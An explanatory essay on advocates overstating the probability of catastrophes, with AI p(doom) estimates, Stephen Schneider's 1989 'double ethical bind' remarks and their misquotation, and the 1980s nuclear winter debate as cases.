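# Strategic exaggeration of catastrophe probabilities by advocates, and what it costs in credibility

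## What counts as exaggerating a catastrophe's probability

Strategic exaggeration means publicly stating that a danger is more likely, or more certain, than one privately believes, in order to move others to act. People who want action against possible catastrophes, such as those from climate change, nuclear war or artificial intelligence (AI), are often accused of it. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) looked back on two decades of such accusations in climate science and noted the usual allegation that scientists overstate threats to win media attention and research funding. Critics still quote the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who in 1989 spoke of a balance between being effective and being honest. In arguments about AI, the accusation is usually about a person's p(doom), or "probability of doom", which is their stated probability that AI will cause human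 extinction or a comparable disaster.

The definition requires a speaker to publicly claim a higher probability than they privately believe, with the aim of moving other people to act. It excludes anyone who believes their own estimate, however extreme. It also excludes people who inflate a danger without wanting anyone to act on it, which is fairly common. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that people often make predictions as small talk or to improve their reputation.

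### Four ways to overstate

The plainest way is to raise the number. An advocate who privately puts a disaster at 5% tells a parliamentary committee 20%. (The case is invented; real ones are hard to document, for reasons that will become clear.)

An advocate can also exaggerate by repeating an estimate accurately but leaving out its caveats. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable" and, as Harford reports, added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Someone who shared that doubt but repeated only the 10% would make the danger sound much better understood than they thought it was.

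Advocates can also exaggerate a catastrophe's probability by presenting the worst case as the expected case. A worst-case scenario describes the most harmful outcome thought possible, but doesn't indicate how likely it is. *The catastrophe narrative* (2018), a collection of public statements on a blog critical of climate warnings, includes Stephen Hawking's remark that Donald Trump's action "could push the Earth over the brink, to become like Venus", with sulphuric acid for rain. Anyone who repeats this remark without the "could" is predicting an outcome that Hawking only called possible.

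Finally, an advocate can set a deadline for avoiding catastrophe. In 2006 the Dutch and British prime ministers, Jan Peter Balkenende and Tony Blair, wrote to other European leaders that they had "only 10 to 15 years" to avoid catastrophic tipping points. A deadline makes a danger feel close and suggests a precision that the science may not have. It also makes the forecast specific enough that people can see if it fails.

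These quotations illustrate the form an overstatement can take, but they don't show that Hawking or Blair believed less than he said, so they may not be overstatements.

### Sincere estimates, honest mistakes and headlines

A very high probability estimate can be honest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) begins by contrasting two computer scientists' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. At least one of them is badly wrong, but that is no reason to think either is lying. Field surveyed AI experts to find out why their views differ so much, and found that those least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety were also the least worried. Unfamiliarity may make experts less worried, or worried experts may be more likely to study the subject. In either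 case, the experts disagree because they hold different beliefs.

Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists named estimates from LeCun's under 0.01% to Yampolskiy's 99.9% (the figure differs slightly from Field's), and notes that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The estimates also cover different time spans. A researcher could honestly give 5% for extinction within ten years and 30% for a permanent loss of human control at any time, but a hostile listener who heard both numbers would suspect a trick.

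Honest errors are a separate category. In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) recalls colleagues who predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s solely by extending an exponential curve. Schmidt criticized the missing physics and the "misplaced confidence", but he did not accuse them of bad faith. He also gives an example of an error in the opposite direction, a 2008 claim of imminent global cooling that had an equally weak basis.

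The usual check on honest error is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made such checks possible for expert predictions by insisting on an objective measure and a deadline, and then waiting. Harford points out that waiting is unsatisfactory when the prediction is that everybody dies. A single survival is weak evidence anyway, since a person who gives a 10% chance of disaster expects no disaster nine times out of ten. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. People can observe the small disasters, and the forecasters' record on those may help in judging their forecasts of large ones. The forecasters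 put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

A fair judgement of an advocate has to rest on the advocate's own words, because journalists can exaggerate a claim when they report it. The University of New South Wales (UNSW 2023) says the mass media very commonly seize on sensational new results that look less sensational in hindsight. Journalists can also make a claim more alarming by accident. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quoted him correctly but a few paragraphs later gave his deadline as 2030, which was about four years away instead of ten. She was arguing that readers should ignore the number, so she had no reason to make it more frightening.

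### Probability and stakes

Advocates can also demand drastic action while giving a low number, and people sometimes mistake this for exaggeration. Suppose that some technology has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. The expected number of deaths is the number who would die multiplied by the chance that they do:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

The Second World War killed roughly 80 million people. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe that deadly from 1% to 0.9% would save 80,000 expected lives, and most governments would pay a great deal for that. How likely a disaster is and how bad it would be are separate quantities, so an advocate can argue for caution from the severity alone, without inflating the probability to 2%.

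People do argue this way. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says he is far too uncertain to press any particular view of the probability. He still thinks the work is worth doing, because lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, told Fortune (2025) that catastrophes such as extinction are so bad that even a 1% chance is "not acceptable".

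People can take this too far without misstating anything. In PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind reads out an account of Dick Cheney, then US vice-president, reacting to the possibility that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida build a nuclear weapon. Cheney said that if the chance was 1%, the government had to treat it as a certainty "in terms of our response". He added that this was not a matter of analysis. Cheney didn't exaggerate the probability, but his rule gives the danger a hundred times the weight it would get from multiplying the harm by its probability, and it ignores what the response costs and whether it works.

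One reason advocates inflate a catastrophe's probability, even when the stakes are high enough to justify action at a low probability, is that many listeners distrust multiplying small probabilities by large numbers of lives. If enough lives are at stake, that calculation seems to justify spending any amount on any remote possibility. An advocate who meets this objection will want to say that the possibility is not remote.

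Another reason is that audiences often treat small chances as zero. The evidence comes mostly from insurance. In the laboratory studies of *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more cover against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, the reverse of what one would expect if they cared most about ruin. One proposed explanation was that people refuse to protect themselves against risks below some threshold of probability. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) suggest in *Neglecting Disaster* that such a threshold might exist because finding out the true chance of a rare event takes effort, which many people do not think worthwhile even when the insurance is cheap. If citizens treat warnings as they treat insurance, they will ignore a 1% risk despite its 80 million expected deaths, but an advocate who says 10% might get over the threshold.

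That step from insurance to public warnings is an inference, and the pattern is inconsistent even within insurance. *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets* describes the demand for catastrophe cover as "bimodal", meaning that some people neglect rare disasters while others are very keen to insure against them. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) adds in *Probability Neglect* that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider its likelihood. Together, these accounts suggest that overstating the probability would be effective with a calm audience that ignores risks below some threshold, while a vivid worst case would be more effective with a frightened audience.

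Scientists may also be tempted to understate a risk. Schmidt describes an argument that frightening messages fail to engage people, so scientists should play down the worst outcomes to preserve hope. He doubts that many do so. But the argument means that a listener who knows only that a speaker wants to have an effect cannot tell whether the speaker will exaggerate or understate the risk.

### Alarming and alarmist

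Critics of a warning tend to call it alarmist, a word that conflates frightening people with going beyond the evidence. Risbey (2008), in *The new climate discourse*, distinguishes alarming claims, which are frightening and may be well founded, from alarmist claims, which are more frightening than their evidence allows.

Risbey, an Australian climatologist, was answering a colleague, Mike Hulme, who had complained in 2006 that campaigners were replacing the careful language of science with the language of fear. Hulme's examples included Blair's 10 to 15 years. For each disputed word, including "catastrophic", "rapid", "urgent" and "irreversible", Risbey asked whether the ordinary meaning was consistent with the science, inconsistent with it, or ambiguous.

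"Rapid", for instance, is a relative term. Risbey counts a change as rapid when a system needs at least as long to respond as the change takes. Farmers can rotate their crops about as fast as temperatures rise, so the warming is not rapid for them. A city may need decades to rebuild its water supply, so a fall in rainfall over ten years is rapid for the city. Whether "catastrophic" is the right word depends, in his treatment, on how fast the ice sheets melt. Losing the Greenland ice sheet would raise the sea by about 7 metres, and losing the West Antarctic sheet would raise it by about 5. If that happened over a few hundred years, it would drown many coastal cities, which is catastrophic by any reasonable definition. If it took thousands of years, people would have time to adapt, and the word would be ambiguous. Climatologists at the time disagreed about how fast the ice would melt, and this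 disagreement explains much of what looked like a quarrel over tone.

Risbey concluded that the words were, on balance, consistent with the science. That conclusion deserves some caution, since he says at the outset that he shares the more alarmed view and admits that his ratings are subjective. His method is more useful than his conclusion because it bases the argument on evidence. Risbey (2011) later stated the principle in *Speaking science to climate policy*, writing, "It's not alarmist to describe the threat accurately". He has also accepted that strong words are vague, and told Joubert (2020), in *War of Words*, that scientists who use them must work harder to supply the context.

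Strategic exaggeration means claiming more than the speaker believes. It differs from alarmism, which means claiming more than the evidence supports. The Arctic forecasters whom Schmidt criticised may have sincerely believed their alarmist forecasts. An advocate who privately believes the probability of a catastrophe is 1% but announces 10% has deceived the audience, even if the best evidence turns out to support 10%.

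### Evidence of private belief

A critic can show that a claim is alarmist by comparing it with the evidence. Showing that it is a strategic exaggeration also requires evidence of what the speaker privately believed, such as a letter, a memo, or a lower figure given to colleagues in the same month. Critics rarely have such evidence, so they argue from the speaker's motives instead.

Motive alone is occasionally enough to suggest that a prediction is insincere. Harford retells a story about Louis XI of France, who had decided to execute his astrologer and first asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. It is easy to guess that he said this to save his life. But few motives are that strong or fit a prediction that closely. A scientist with a grant or a safety researcher with a salary has some interest in being heard, and may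 also believe every word. Schmidt notes that the theory of strategic optimism requires the supposedly strategic optimists to be "cynically promoting feelings that they do not share", and he finds the evidence slim. It is fair to ask for the same evidence when someone is accused of scaremongering.

A speaker's assurance that they are sincere is weak evidence that they are, because an insincere speaker would say the same. Hubinger, for example, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone.

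Surveys help somewhat more, since researchers have less to gain from giving a frightening answer on a form than on camera. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority gave much higher figures than the rest. A public claim of 10% falls between the two, so it is hard to call it inflated by the standard of what researchers report, though Hubinger's figure had a ten-year limit and the survey did not. A survey also cannot show what any one named speaker believes.

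The outcome also can't settle whether someone exaggerated, because a person can overstate what they believe and still predict less than what happens. Brysse and colleagues compared past climate projections with later measurements and found that scientists had more often predicted too little than too much. In 2001 the United Nations' climate panel projected a sea-level rise of under 2 millimetres a year, but the measured rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. This is good evidence against the charge that the panel's projections were alarmist, but only indirect evidence about whether they were sincere.

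Anyone judging a particular case therefore has to answer four questions. What did the speaker say, including how they defined the catastrophe, what deadline they gave and how they hedged? What did they believe at the time, and what is the evidence for that? What happened afterwards? How did the public's trust change?

The question about trust is easy to get wrong because trust can fall for reasons unrelated to a failed warning. One is partisan sorting, in which people's beliefs about a factual risk come to follow their party or ideology. It can start with an elite cue, in which a prominent figure signals to followers which view goes with their side. Joubert reports that President Trump attacked climate "alarmists" as "prophets of doom" in a speech at Davos in January 2020. A supporter could have trusted climate scientists less after that speech without ever having heard one exaggerate.

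## Stephen Schneider's "double ethical bind", 1988 to 1996

Critics know Stephen Schneider mainly for a few sentences in a 1989 magazine interview. He had described the problem he raised there a year earlier, and more carefully, in *Climatic Change*, the journal he edited. He was responding to the American summer of 1988, when heat, drought and forest fires put the greenhouse effect on the covers of the news weeklies. Reporters, politicians and business groups asked many scientists, including Schneider, then at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, whether the greenhouse effect had caused the weather.

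Schneider afterwards wrote an editorial, *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* (1988). He had long argued that by about 2050 emissions could change the climate more than anything on record, so he was glad of the attention, but he disliked how it had come about. Television mostly showed ruined crops and dried-up rivers, with about ten seconds of coloured arrows to explain the physics. The more immediate cause of the drought in May and June was a jet stream out of position, which sent storms up into Canada. Only the better reports mentioned that scientists disagreed about blaming one year's weather on a global trend.

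Schneider thought an unusually cold, wet summer in 1989 was quite possible, and he feared that climate scientists would then lose the public's interest and "some of our credibility as well". They would lose it over a claim that journalists had mostly made for them.

Schneider called the scientists' position a "double ethical bind". Their loyalty to the scientific method required them to state every caveat. But most of them also wanted to make the world better, which he thought obliged them to admit their values openly and then work to promote them. These loyalties conflicted on television, where a twenty-second spot could reach 50 million Americans but left no time for caveats. He had no formula for the balance "between being effective and being honest", and he asked his colleagues to experiment with phrases that the public would understand and that did not do "too much damage" to the science.

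### Loaded dice

Schneider experimented with a metaphor that compared a region's summer to a roll of gigantic dice with 120 faces, some warm, some cold, some wet, some dry. In this metaphor, greenhouse gases replace a few of the cold faces with warm ones. This loads the dice, but nobody can tell that from a single roll.

Some invented numbers show how much the metaphor gets right. Suppose 40 of the 120 faces used to be hot and greenhouse gases have made another 20 hot, so that the chance of a hot summer has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. Someone who thinks the dice are as likely to be loaded as fair then sees one hot summer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the dice are loaded becomes:

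(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 0.6

One hot summer raises this person's confidence from 50% to 60%. A summer that wasn't hot would have lowered it to about 43%. Reaching 95% would take about fifty summers, half of them hot. A cold 1989 would have made a scientist look foolish for telling the public in 1988 that the heat proved global warming, but it would not have contradicted the claim that the dice were loaded.

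The metaphor also implies some urgency, because anyone who waits for more rolls before acting lets the gases build up and has to adapt to a larger change. Schneider added that the choice between acting and waiting is a value judgement, which no scientific test can settle.

The dice metaphor illustrates only one kind of uncertainty, as Chris Russill points out in a 2010 article on Schneider's views. The climatologist Judith Curry quotes the article at length in *Stephen Schneider and the "Double Ethical Bind" of Climate Change Communication*. A gambler can learn the odds of a die by rolling it often enough, but estimating how heavily greenhouse gases will load the climate of 2050 is partly a matter of expert judgement about a complicated system. Schneider drew this distinction in his later papers. The metaphor accurately shows what one summer can prove, but it shows little about how wrong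 scientists might be about the loading.

### The interview in *Discover*

In October 1989 *Discover* magazine published an interview with Schneider by the writer Jonathan Schell. In a nine-sentence passage that became famous, Schneider first says that scientists have a duty, which he compares to a witness's oath, to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". He then says that scientists are also human beings who, like most people, want a better world, which in this case means a lower risk of disastrous climate change.

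Lowering the risk, Schneider continues, takes broad public support, which requires capturing people's imagination, and that requires a great deal of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he says, make simplified and dramatic statements, and make "little mention of any doubts we might have".

Schneider qualifies this in the last three sentences. He says that no formula can solve what he calls the "double ethical bind", and that each scientist must decide on the right balance between effectiveness and honesty. He then adds, "I hope that means being both."

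An editorial in the *Detroit News* quoted a shortened version of the passage. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) prints the two versions together. The newspaper kept the lines about scary scenarios and balance, but dropped the comparison with the oath, the wish for a better world, the term "double ethical bind" and the final sentence. As a result, "To do that" follows the remark that scientists are human beings and refers to nothing. Schneider called it "a major misquote" when the blog's author wrote to him about it.

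Without the final sentence, Schneider's "balance" between effectiveness and honesty sounds as if scientists should give up some honesty to gain influence. The final sentence expresses his hope that nobody has to make that trade, but it doesn't withdraw the "have to" three sentences earlier. In the 1988 editorial, he included the sentence about balance without expressing that hope, although he went on to urge colleagues to communicate "honestly and effectively".

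### Julian Simon's version and Schneider's reply

The most damaging version came from Julian Simon, a business professor at the University of Maryland who argued that almost every measure of human welfare was improving. In *Resources and Population*, published in the American Physical Society's newsletter, *APS News*, in March 1996, he offered to bet a week's or a month's pay that any such trend would continue. Someone had asked whether warnings of doom might have helped bring about the improvements. Simon replied that he had no quarrel with a warner who was honestly mistaken, but that some forecasts were "knowingly exaggerated or false".

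Simon's only evidence for this charge of strategic exaggeration was a quotation from Schneider. It began with the words "Scientist should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon also replaced the passage about the double ethical bind with an ellipsis and left out Schneider's final sentence.

Simon told the newsletter's editor about the error, but too late to stop the issue. APS News (1996) printed a correction on the front page of its August/September issue and gave Schneider space inside to reply. Schneider wrote that he had already told Simon the quotation's context in November 1995, when they debated on Australian television. Before this quarrel, Schneider and the biologist Paul Ehrlich had offered to bet Simon that 15 environmental trends would get worse. Simon had declined, saying that he didn't bet on particular physical conditions such as the ozone layer.

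Schneider wrote that he had been expressing disdain for a system of soundbites, and had campaigned for years against the idea that ends justify means. He complained that his critics always left out his two remedies. One is to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. The other is to write at every length, from editorials to articles to books, so that anyone who hears the short version can look up the caveats. He also wanted scientists to say which of their probabilities rest on judgement, and to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions while "what to do" is a choice about values.

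Schneider used the dice in his 1988 editorial, a year before the interview, and wrote there that he had been using them for a couple of years, so the remedies were not excuses he invented afterwards. He was still recommending both remedies in 2009, according to Mongabay's *Mass media screwing up global warming reporting says renowned climatologist* (2009).

A metaphor works better than a book because it serves as the soundbite and so reaches the same audience, while only a few people will look for the book. The book gives a scientist a defence against the charge of hiding doubts, but it does little for a viewer who saw only twenty seconds of television.

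The correction didn't stop Simon's version from circulating either. Schneider had printed the full passage with Simon's invented words inserted in square brackets, to show readers what he had not said. DeSmog, a website that documents campaigns against climate science, found the altered quotation in a 2014 court brief. The brief quotes nearly the whole passage, includes Simon's "stretching the truth" phrase without the brackets, omits the last sentence, and cites Schneider's own rebuttal as the source.

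| Part of the passage | *Detroit News* | Simon, 1996 | Court brief, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to tell the whole truth, with every caveat | dropped | dropped | kept |
| Wish to lower the risk of climate change | dropped | dropped | kept |
| "Stretching the truth" | absent | added | added |
| Scary scenarios, few doubts | kept | kept | kept |
| The "double ethical bind", with no formula | dropped | dropped | kept |
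| Balance of effectiveness and honesty | kept | kept | kept |
| Hope of being both | dropped | dropped | dropped |

Other writers passed on shortened versions of Schneider's statement without Simon's addition. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), compared the cuts in *Google and the quote doctors* and guessed how the quotation had spread. He traced it from Bjørn Lomborg, who gave the full text in a footnote, through *The Economist* and a *Guardian* article to the sociologist Frank Furedi. Quiggin thought these critics had done what they accused Schneider of doing by leaving out his qualifications to make a more dramatic statement for a cause they considered good.

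### Is the full text any better?

Reading the whole passage did not reassure everyone. Paul Roman, a physicist, wrote to the newsletter after reading Schneider's reply. In *We Shouldn't Have to Choose Between Effectiveness & Honesty*, he agreed that Simon had misquoted Schneider but thought that, apart from "a crude overstatement", the misquotation had captured what Schneider meant. Schneider did write that scientists have to make little mention of their doubts, and he then presented honesty as one of two things to be balanced. Roman thought a scientist has no alternative to honesty. He added that people who had lived in Europe between 1930 and 1990 were tired of self-appointed saviours with flexible ethics.

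This is a serious objection, and the missing sentence doesn't resolve it. The "doubts we might have" are the speaker's own, and keeping quiet about them can exaggerate a danger even if every word is true. The editorial's request for phrases that don't do "too much damage" implies that they will do some.

In Schneider's defence, the passage contains two incompatible demands, to include all the doubts and to mention few of them. He can't have been recommending both, so it makes sense to read him as describing a conflict. The editorial supports that reading, since he writes there that promoting concern usually means offering few caveats, "at least, if you want media coverage". The "have to" in the interview refers to what the media demand of anyone who wants coverage, and he is complaining about that demand.

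Schneider's explanations of the passage vary a little. In 1996 he called it a criticism of soundbites. He later told the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, in Bunting's *No grey areas in a green's world* (2003), that it was a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media, and that he had explained his remedies to Schell at the time. He may well have been joking about the tone, but it's harder to believe that he was joking about the substance, because he had made the same argument in earnest to readers of his own journal.

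Schneider's conduct is better evidence. In the 1980s he publicly argued that a "nuclear winter" would be milder than its first proponents warned. He told Bunting that groups like Greenpeace "very often grab the worst case". In a televised discussion in 2010, part of which Curry reprints, an audience member complained that no climate scientist ever played down the doomsday stories. Schneider answered that he had been doing so for 40 years, and that in every speech he called "end of the world" and "good for you" the two least likely outcomes. He also said that he would not take a 10% risk with the planet's life support, and made clear that this reflected his own values.

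So in the interview, Schneider thought that the media punished doubt, and he was willing to consider keeping quiet about his own doubts. He didn't state any danger as likelier than he believed. To support "knowingly exaggerated", Simon needed a forecast and some sign that Schneider privately expected less, and he produced neither.

The passage still hurt Schneider's credibility with some readers. Bunting found that hundreds of publications had repeated it, including a website about taxidermy. Several commenters on the ClimateSight post had come to check the quotation and trusted Schneider less after reading it in full. One of them accepted that the evidence justified big changes for the sake of the environment and objected only to tainting it with half-truths. Blog commenters are an unusual sample, so their comments can't show what the wider public thought, but they show that the full text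 could put off someone who already agreed with him about the danger.

### Does a short broadcast excuse leaving out the doubts?

The interview suggests a defence of one-sided warnings that Schneider himself never quite made. On this view, a short broadcast forces a speaker to leave things out, and leaving things out is not deceiving. Even if the omissions mislead a few people, the danger the speaker is warning about is grave enough to permit them.

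At an ordinary speaking pace, a person can say about fifty words in twenty seconds. "Greenhouse gases load the dice towards hot summers, but nobody can tell from one summer whether the dice are loaded" is twenty words long. A scientist with so little time has to leave out the jet stream, the temperature records and the disputes about models, but can still admit doubt. If a hedged sentence never gets on air, that is because an editor prefers an unhedged one, and a scientist can resist an editor's preference but not a time limit. Schneider's editorial also cites no evidence that audiences react badly to hedging, which experimenters have since studied.

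Curry thinks the bind is partly self-inflicted. She argues that it arises only when a scientist tries to influence the public and policy, and that a scientist who talks to a reporter about their latest finding doesn't face it. Her argument has considerable merit, because Schneider himself traced the second half of the bind to the wish to promote one's values. Without that wish, a scientist has no reason to prefer omissions that frighten people to omissions that reassure them.

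Curry's objection explains why an advocate's omissions are likely to favor one side, but scientists with no cause to promote also get only twenty seconds from a reporter and have to leave things out. In 1988 reporters approached them, and a scientist who answered "I only discuss my own papers" would have left viewers with only the pictures of dead crops. Schneider warned colleagues who stayed silent that other people would describe their science for them, perhaps badly.

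Russill suggests instead that the bind may come from how people think about precaution. Advocates will be tempted to hide doubts from an audience that believes a government should act only on proven dangers, because every admitted doubt is then a reason to wait. They can admit doubt and still win the argument if the audience accepts that an uncertain danger can be worth insuring against. Schneider's dice could support that argument, since they show that uncertainty could make the outcome worse as easily as better. But Russill complains that Schneider spent much of his effort teaching scientists to fit in with journalists' habits, which may have helped to entrench habits that needed challenging.

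Omission isn't always deception. Two scientists who commented on John Q's post disagreed about this, drawing on their own experience. One built theoretical models of the Sun. His papers discussed a new estimate of the Sun's heavy elements with all the usual caveats, but he felt justified in telling a reporter that the estimate was simply wrong, because that was his conclusion. The other, who worked in forensics, said that on the witness stand he had to bring up the limits of his results himself rather than wait for cross-examination.

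An omission is probably deceptive if hearing what the speaker left out would change the listener's mind, and acceptable if it wouldn't. If the solar physicist is 99% sure, his caveats would hardly change a newspaper reader's mind. If he were 70% sure and said "simply wrong", the reader would come away far more confident than the physicist was. Schneider's phrase about scientists' own doubts covers both cases, which is why readers can find it either harmless or shocking.

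In the same discussion, the journalist Andrew Brown made the best argument on the other side. He argued that scientists who hear nothing about a subject assume it is complicated, while the public assumes everything is fine. A warning with too many qualifications might leave people believing that, so a cruder one could bring their beliefs closer to the truth.

The philosopher Stephen John developed this thought into a theory in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018). He denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He argues that laypeople who learn from scientists rely on an institution to let through only claims that meet scientific standards, so what the individual speaker privately believes hardly matters. Figdor (2023) sets out this reasoning in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* before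 arguing against it.

He has a fair point about sincerity. Someone who speaks for a scientific panel may have to report a consensus they reject, and a scientist with a strong hunch should often keep it to themselves until other people have checked it. A spokesperson who reports a panel's estimate of 10% while privately believing 5% isn't exaggerating strategically, so long as they make clear whose estimate it is. But this defense applies only to people who speak for institutions, and Schneider was talking about scientists who go on television to advance their own views.

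John makes a more radical case against honesty. He argues that many people wrongly think real scientific experts are never unsure, so an admission of uncertainty sounds to them like incompetence. It may then be better to tell them something falsely precise that leads them to a true belief. His example is a shepherd who sees one wolf and shouts that there is a pack, which brings the villagers running and saves the sheep.

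Figdor finds this inconsistent with the one rule John does impose, a ban on "wishful speaking", which means asserting poorly established claims to serve a goal other than knowledge. John bans it because it treats the audience's beliefs as tools. The shepherd does the same, since he wants the villagers to believe the sheep are in danger only so that they will come. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's view that experts may lie to keep the public's trust.

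The example is also weak as a model for warnings of catastrophe. The villagers should do the same thing whether there is one wolf or six, so lying about the number does little harm. But how much a country should spend on preventing a disaster depends heavily on how likely the disaster is. An advocate who inflates the probability falsifies the figure the audience needs for its decision.

The political theorist Alfred Moore adds a practical objection to benevolent misleading, which John calls "well-leading". In *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, Moore (2018) observes that it works only if the audience already trusts the speaker and doesn't know about it, and that it damages the speaker's credibility if exposed. He thinks the practice is common, and cites the economist Dani Rodrik's account of colleagues who argue about the drawbacks of trade agreements in seminars but keep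 quiet about them in public to avoid giving ammunition to "the barbarians".

*Lying increases trust in science* argues that people trust science less when scientists are open about bad news, and that the remedy is to teach the public that science is fallible. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) warns that trust also erodes when people suspect that someone is withholding information for their own good. Both claims can be true, because hiding a doubt may avoid some immediate loss of trust but risks a greater loss later, when somebody finds out.

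Scientists can explain why they chose the dice metaphor without losing credibility, but they can't expect viewers to believe them after announcing that they leave out their doubts to get on television. Schneider's sentences in *Discover* sounded enough like such an announcement that lawyers were quoting them against other climate scientists 25 years later.

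## Nuclear winter, 1983 to 1991

Nuclear winter, one of the doomsday stories that Schneider played down, is the theory that smoke from burning cities could darken and chill much of the Earth after a nuclear war. Its best-known proponent, the astronomer Carl Sagan, announced it in a Sunday newspaper supplement and used it to argue for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. His related 1991 forecast about burning oil wells proved wrong within months.

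Soot blocks sunlight but lets much of the ground's heat escape to space, so the ground cools. How long the cold lasts depends on how high the soot rises. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but the stratosphere has hardly any rain, so soot can stay there for months or years. An intense fire can push smoke part of the way there. Sunlight then warms the dark particles, which heat the air around them and rise with it, a process called self-lofting.

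Physics Today reported in 1985 that nobody had quantified the effect of smoke from a nuclear war until the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks did so in 1982. They had been studying what such a war would do to the ozone layer, and found that the newer, smaller warheads would do it little harm. Martin (1988) recounts in *Nuclear winter* that they then happened to think about smoke, and that quick calculations suggested it would cause "twilight at noon". They did not estimate how cold it would get.

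### The *Science* paper and Sagan's essay

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan published that estimate in *Nuclear winter*, which appeared in *Science* on 23 December 1983. They calculated that in many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, average light could fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. They called the results "necessarily imprecise" but judged the most probable effects serious. They had some reason to trust their methods. Sagan (1983) wrote in *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the supplement *Parade*, that their calculations of the cooling after volcanic eruptions had agreed well with measurements.

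In the same winter Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, set out the assumptions in enough detail for a reader to check part of the sum by hand. In the main case, a 5,000-megaton war burns 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities and 230,000 of suburbs. On each square centimetre of inner city 10 grams of material burn, and 1.1% of it becomes smoke. In the suburbs 1.5 grams burn, and 3.6% becomes smoke. A square kilometre is 10¹⁰ square centimetres, so the smoke comes to:

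Inner cities: 12,000 × 10¹⁰ × 10 g × 0.011 ≈ 13 million tonnes

Suburbs: 230,000 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 g × 0.036 ≈ 124 million tonnes

Sagan put the threshold for severe cooling at roughly 100 million tonnes of smoke. The estimated total was 137 million tonnes, about nine-tenths of it from the suburbs. If half as much burned there, the total would drop to 75 million tonnes, below the threshold unless other fires made up the difference. Nobody could measure these quantities without a nuclear war, so the result depended heavily on informed guesses.

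Sagan opened the essay by saying that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. He then argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could cause the catastrophe, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. They had about 18,000 strategic warheads at the time, so this meant cutting around 90% or more.

Sagan also raised the possibility of extinction. He quoted a companion paper he had co-written with a group of biologists, which concluded that after a large war "the possibility of the extinction of Homo sapiens cannot be excluded". He gave no probability for this and argued from the stakes instead. He reasoned that if the population stayed constant for another ten million years, some 500 trillion people would be born, so extinction would be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions.

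One passage in the essay comes close to strategic exaggeration. Sagan wrote that winds might moderate the cooling by some 30%, so that temperatures would drop by, say, 30 °C instead of 40. He then left this correction out of the rest of his discussion "to provide a small margin of safety". But he told his readers he was doing so, which let them restore the correction, and he also left out an effect that could have made the cold last longer. Still, a margin of safety suits a bridge better than an argument about disarmament. Making a bridge too strong wastes some steel, but defenders of deterrence argue that cutting an arsenal too far might make war more likely.

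### The charge of politics

Sagan's article in *Parade*, a supplement with a circulation of 30 million, and a two-day public conference in Washington both came about two months before the *Science* paper. According to Martin, the promoters spent at least tens of thousands of dollars on public relations. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account in a libertarian magazine, pointed out that the publicity had come before the paper.

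Other critics went further. *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz, 1986), a *Wall Street Journal* article, opened with Sagan's line about higher standards of evidence and declared the theory dead. The physicist S. Fred Singer, writing for the Independent Institute, called it "politics disguised as science" and said the group had contrived the result. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, quotes two academics. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory", and the climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity".

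The same blog post says that Sagan went so far as to "posit" human extinction, leaving out the words "possibility" and "cannot be excluded". Schneider's critics had shortened his words in much the same way.

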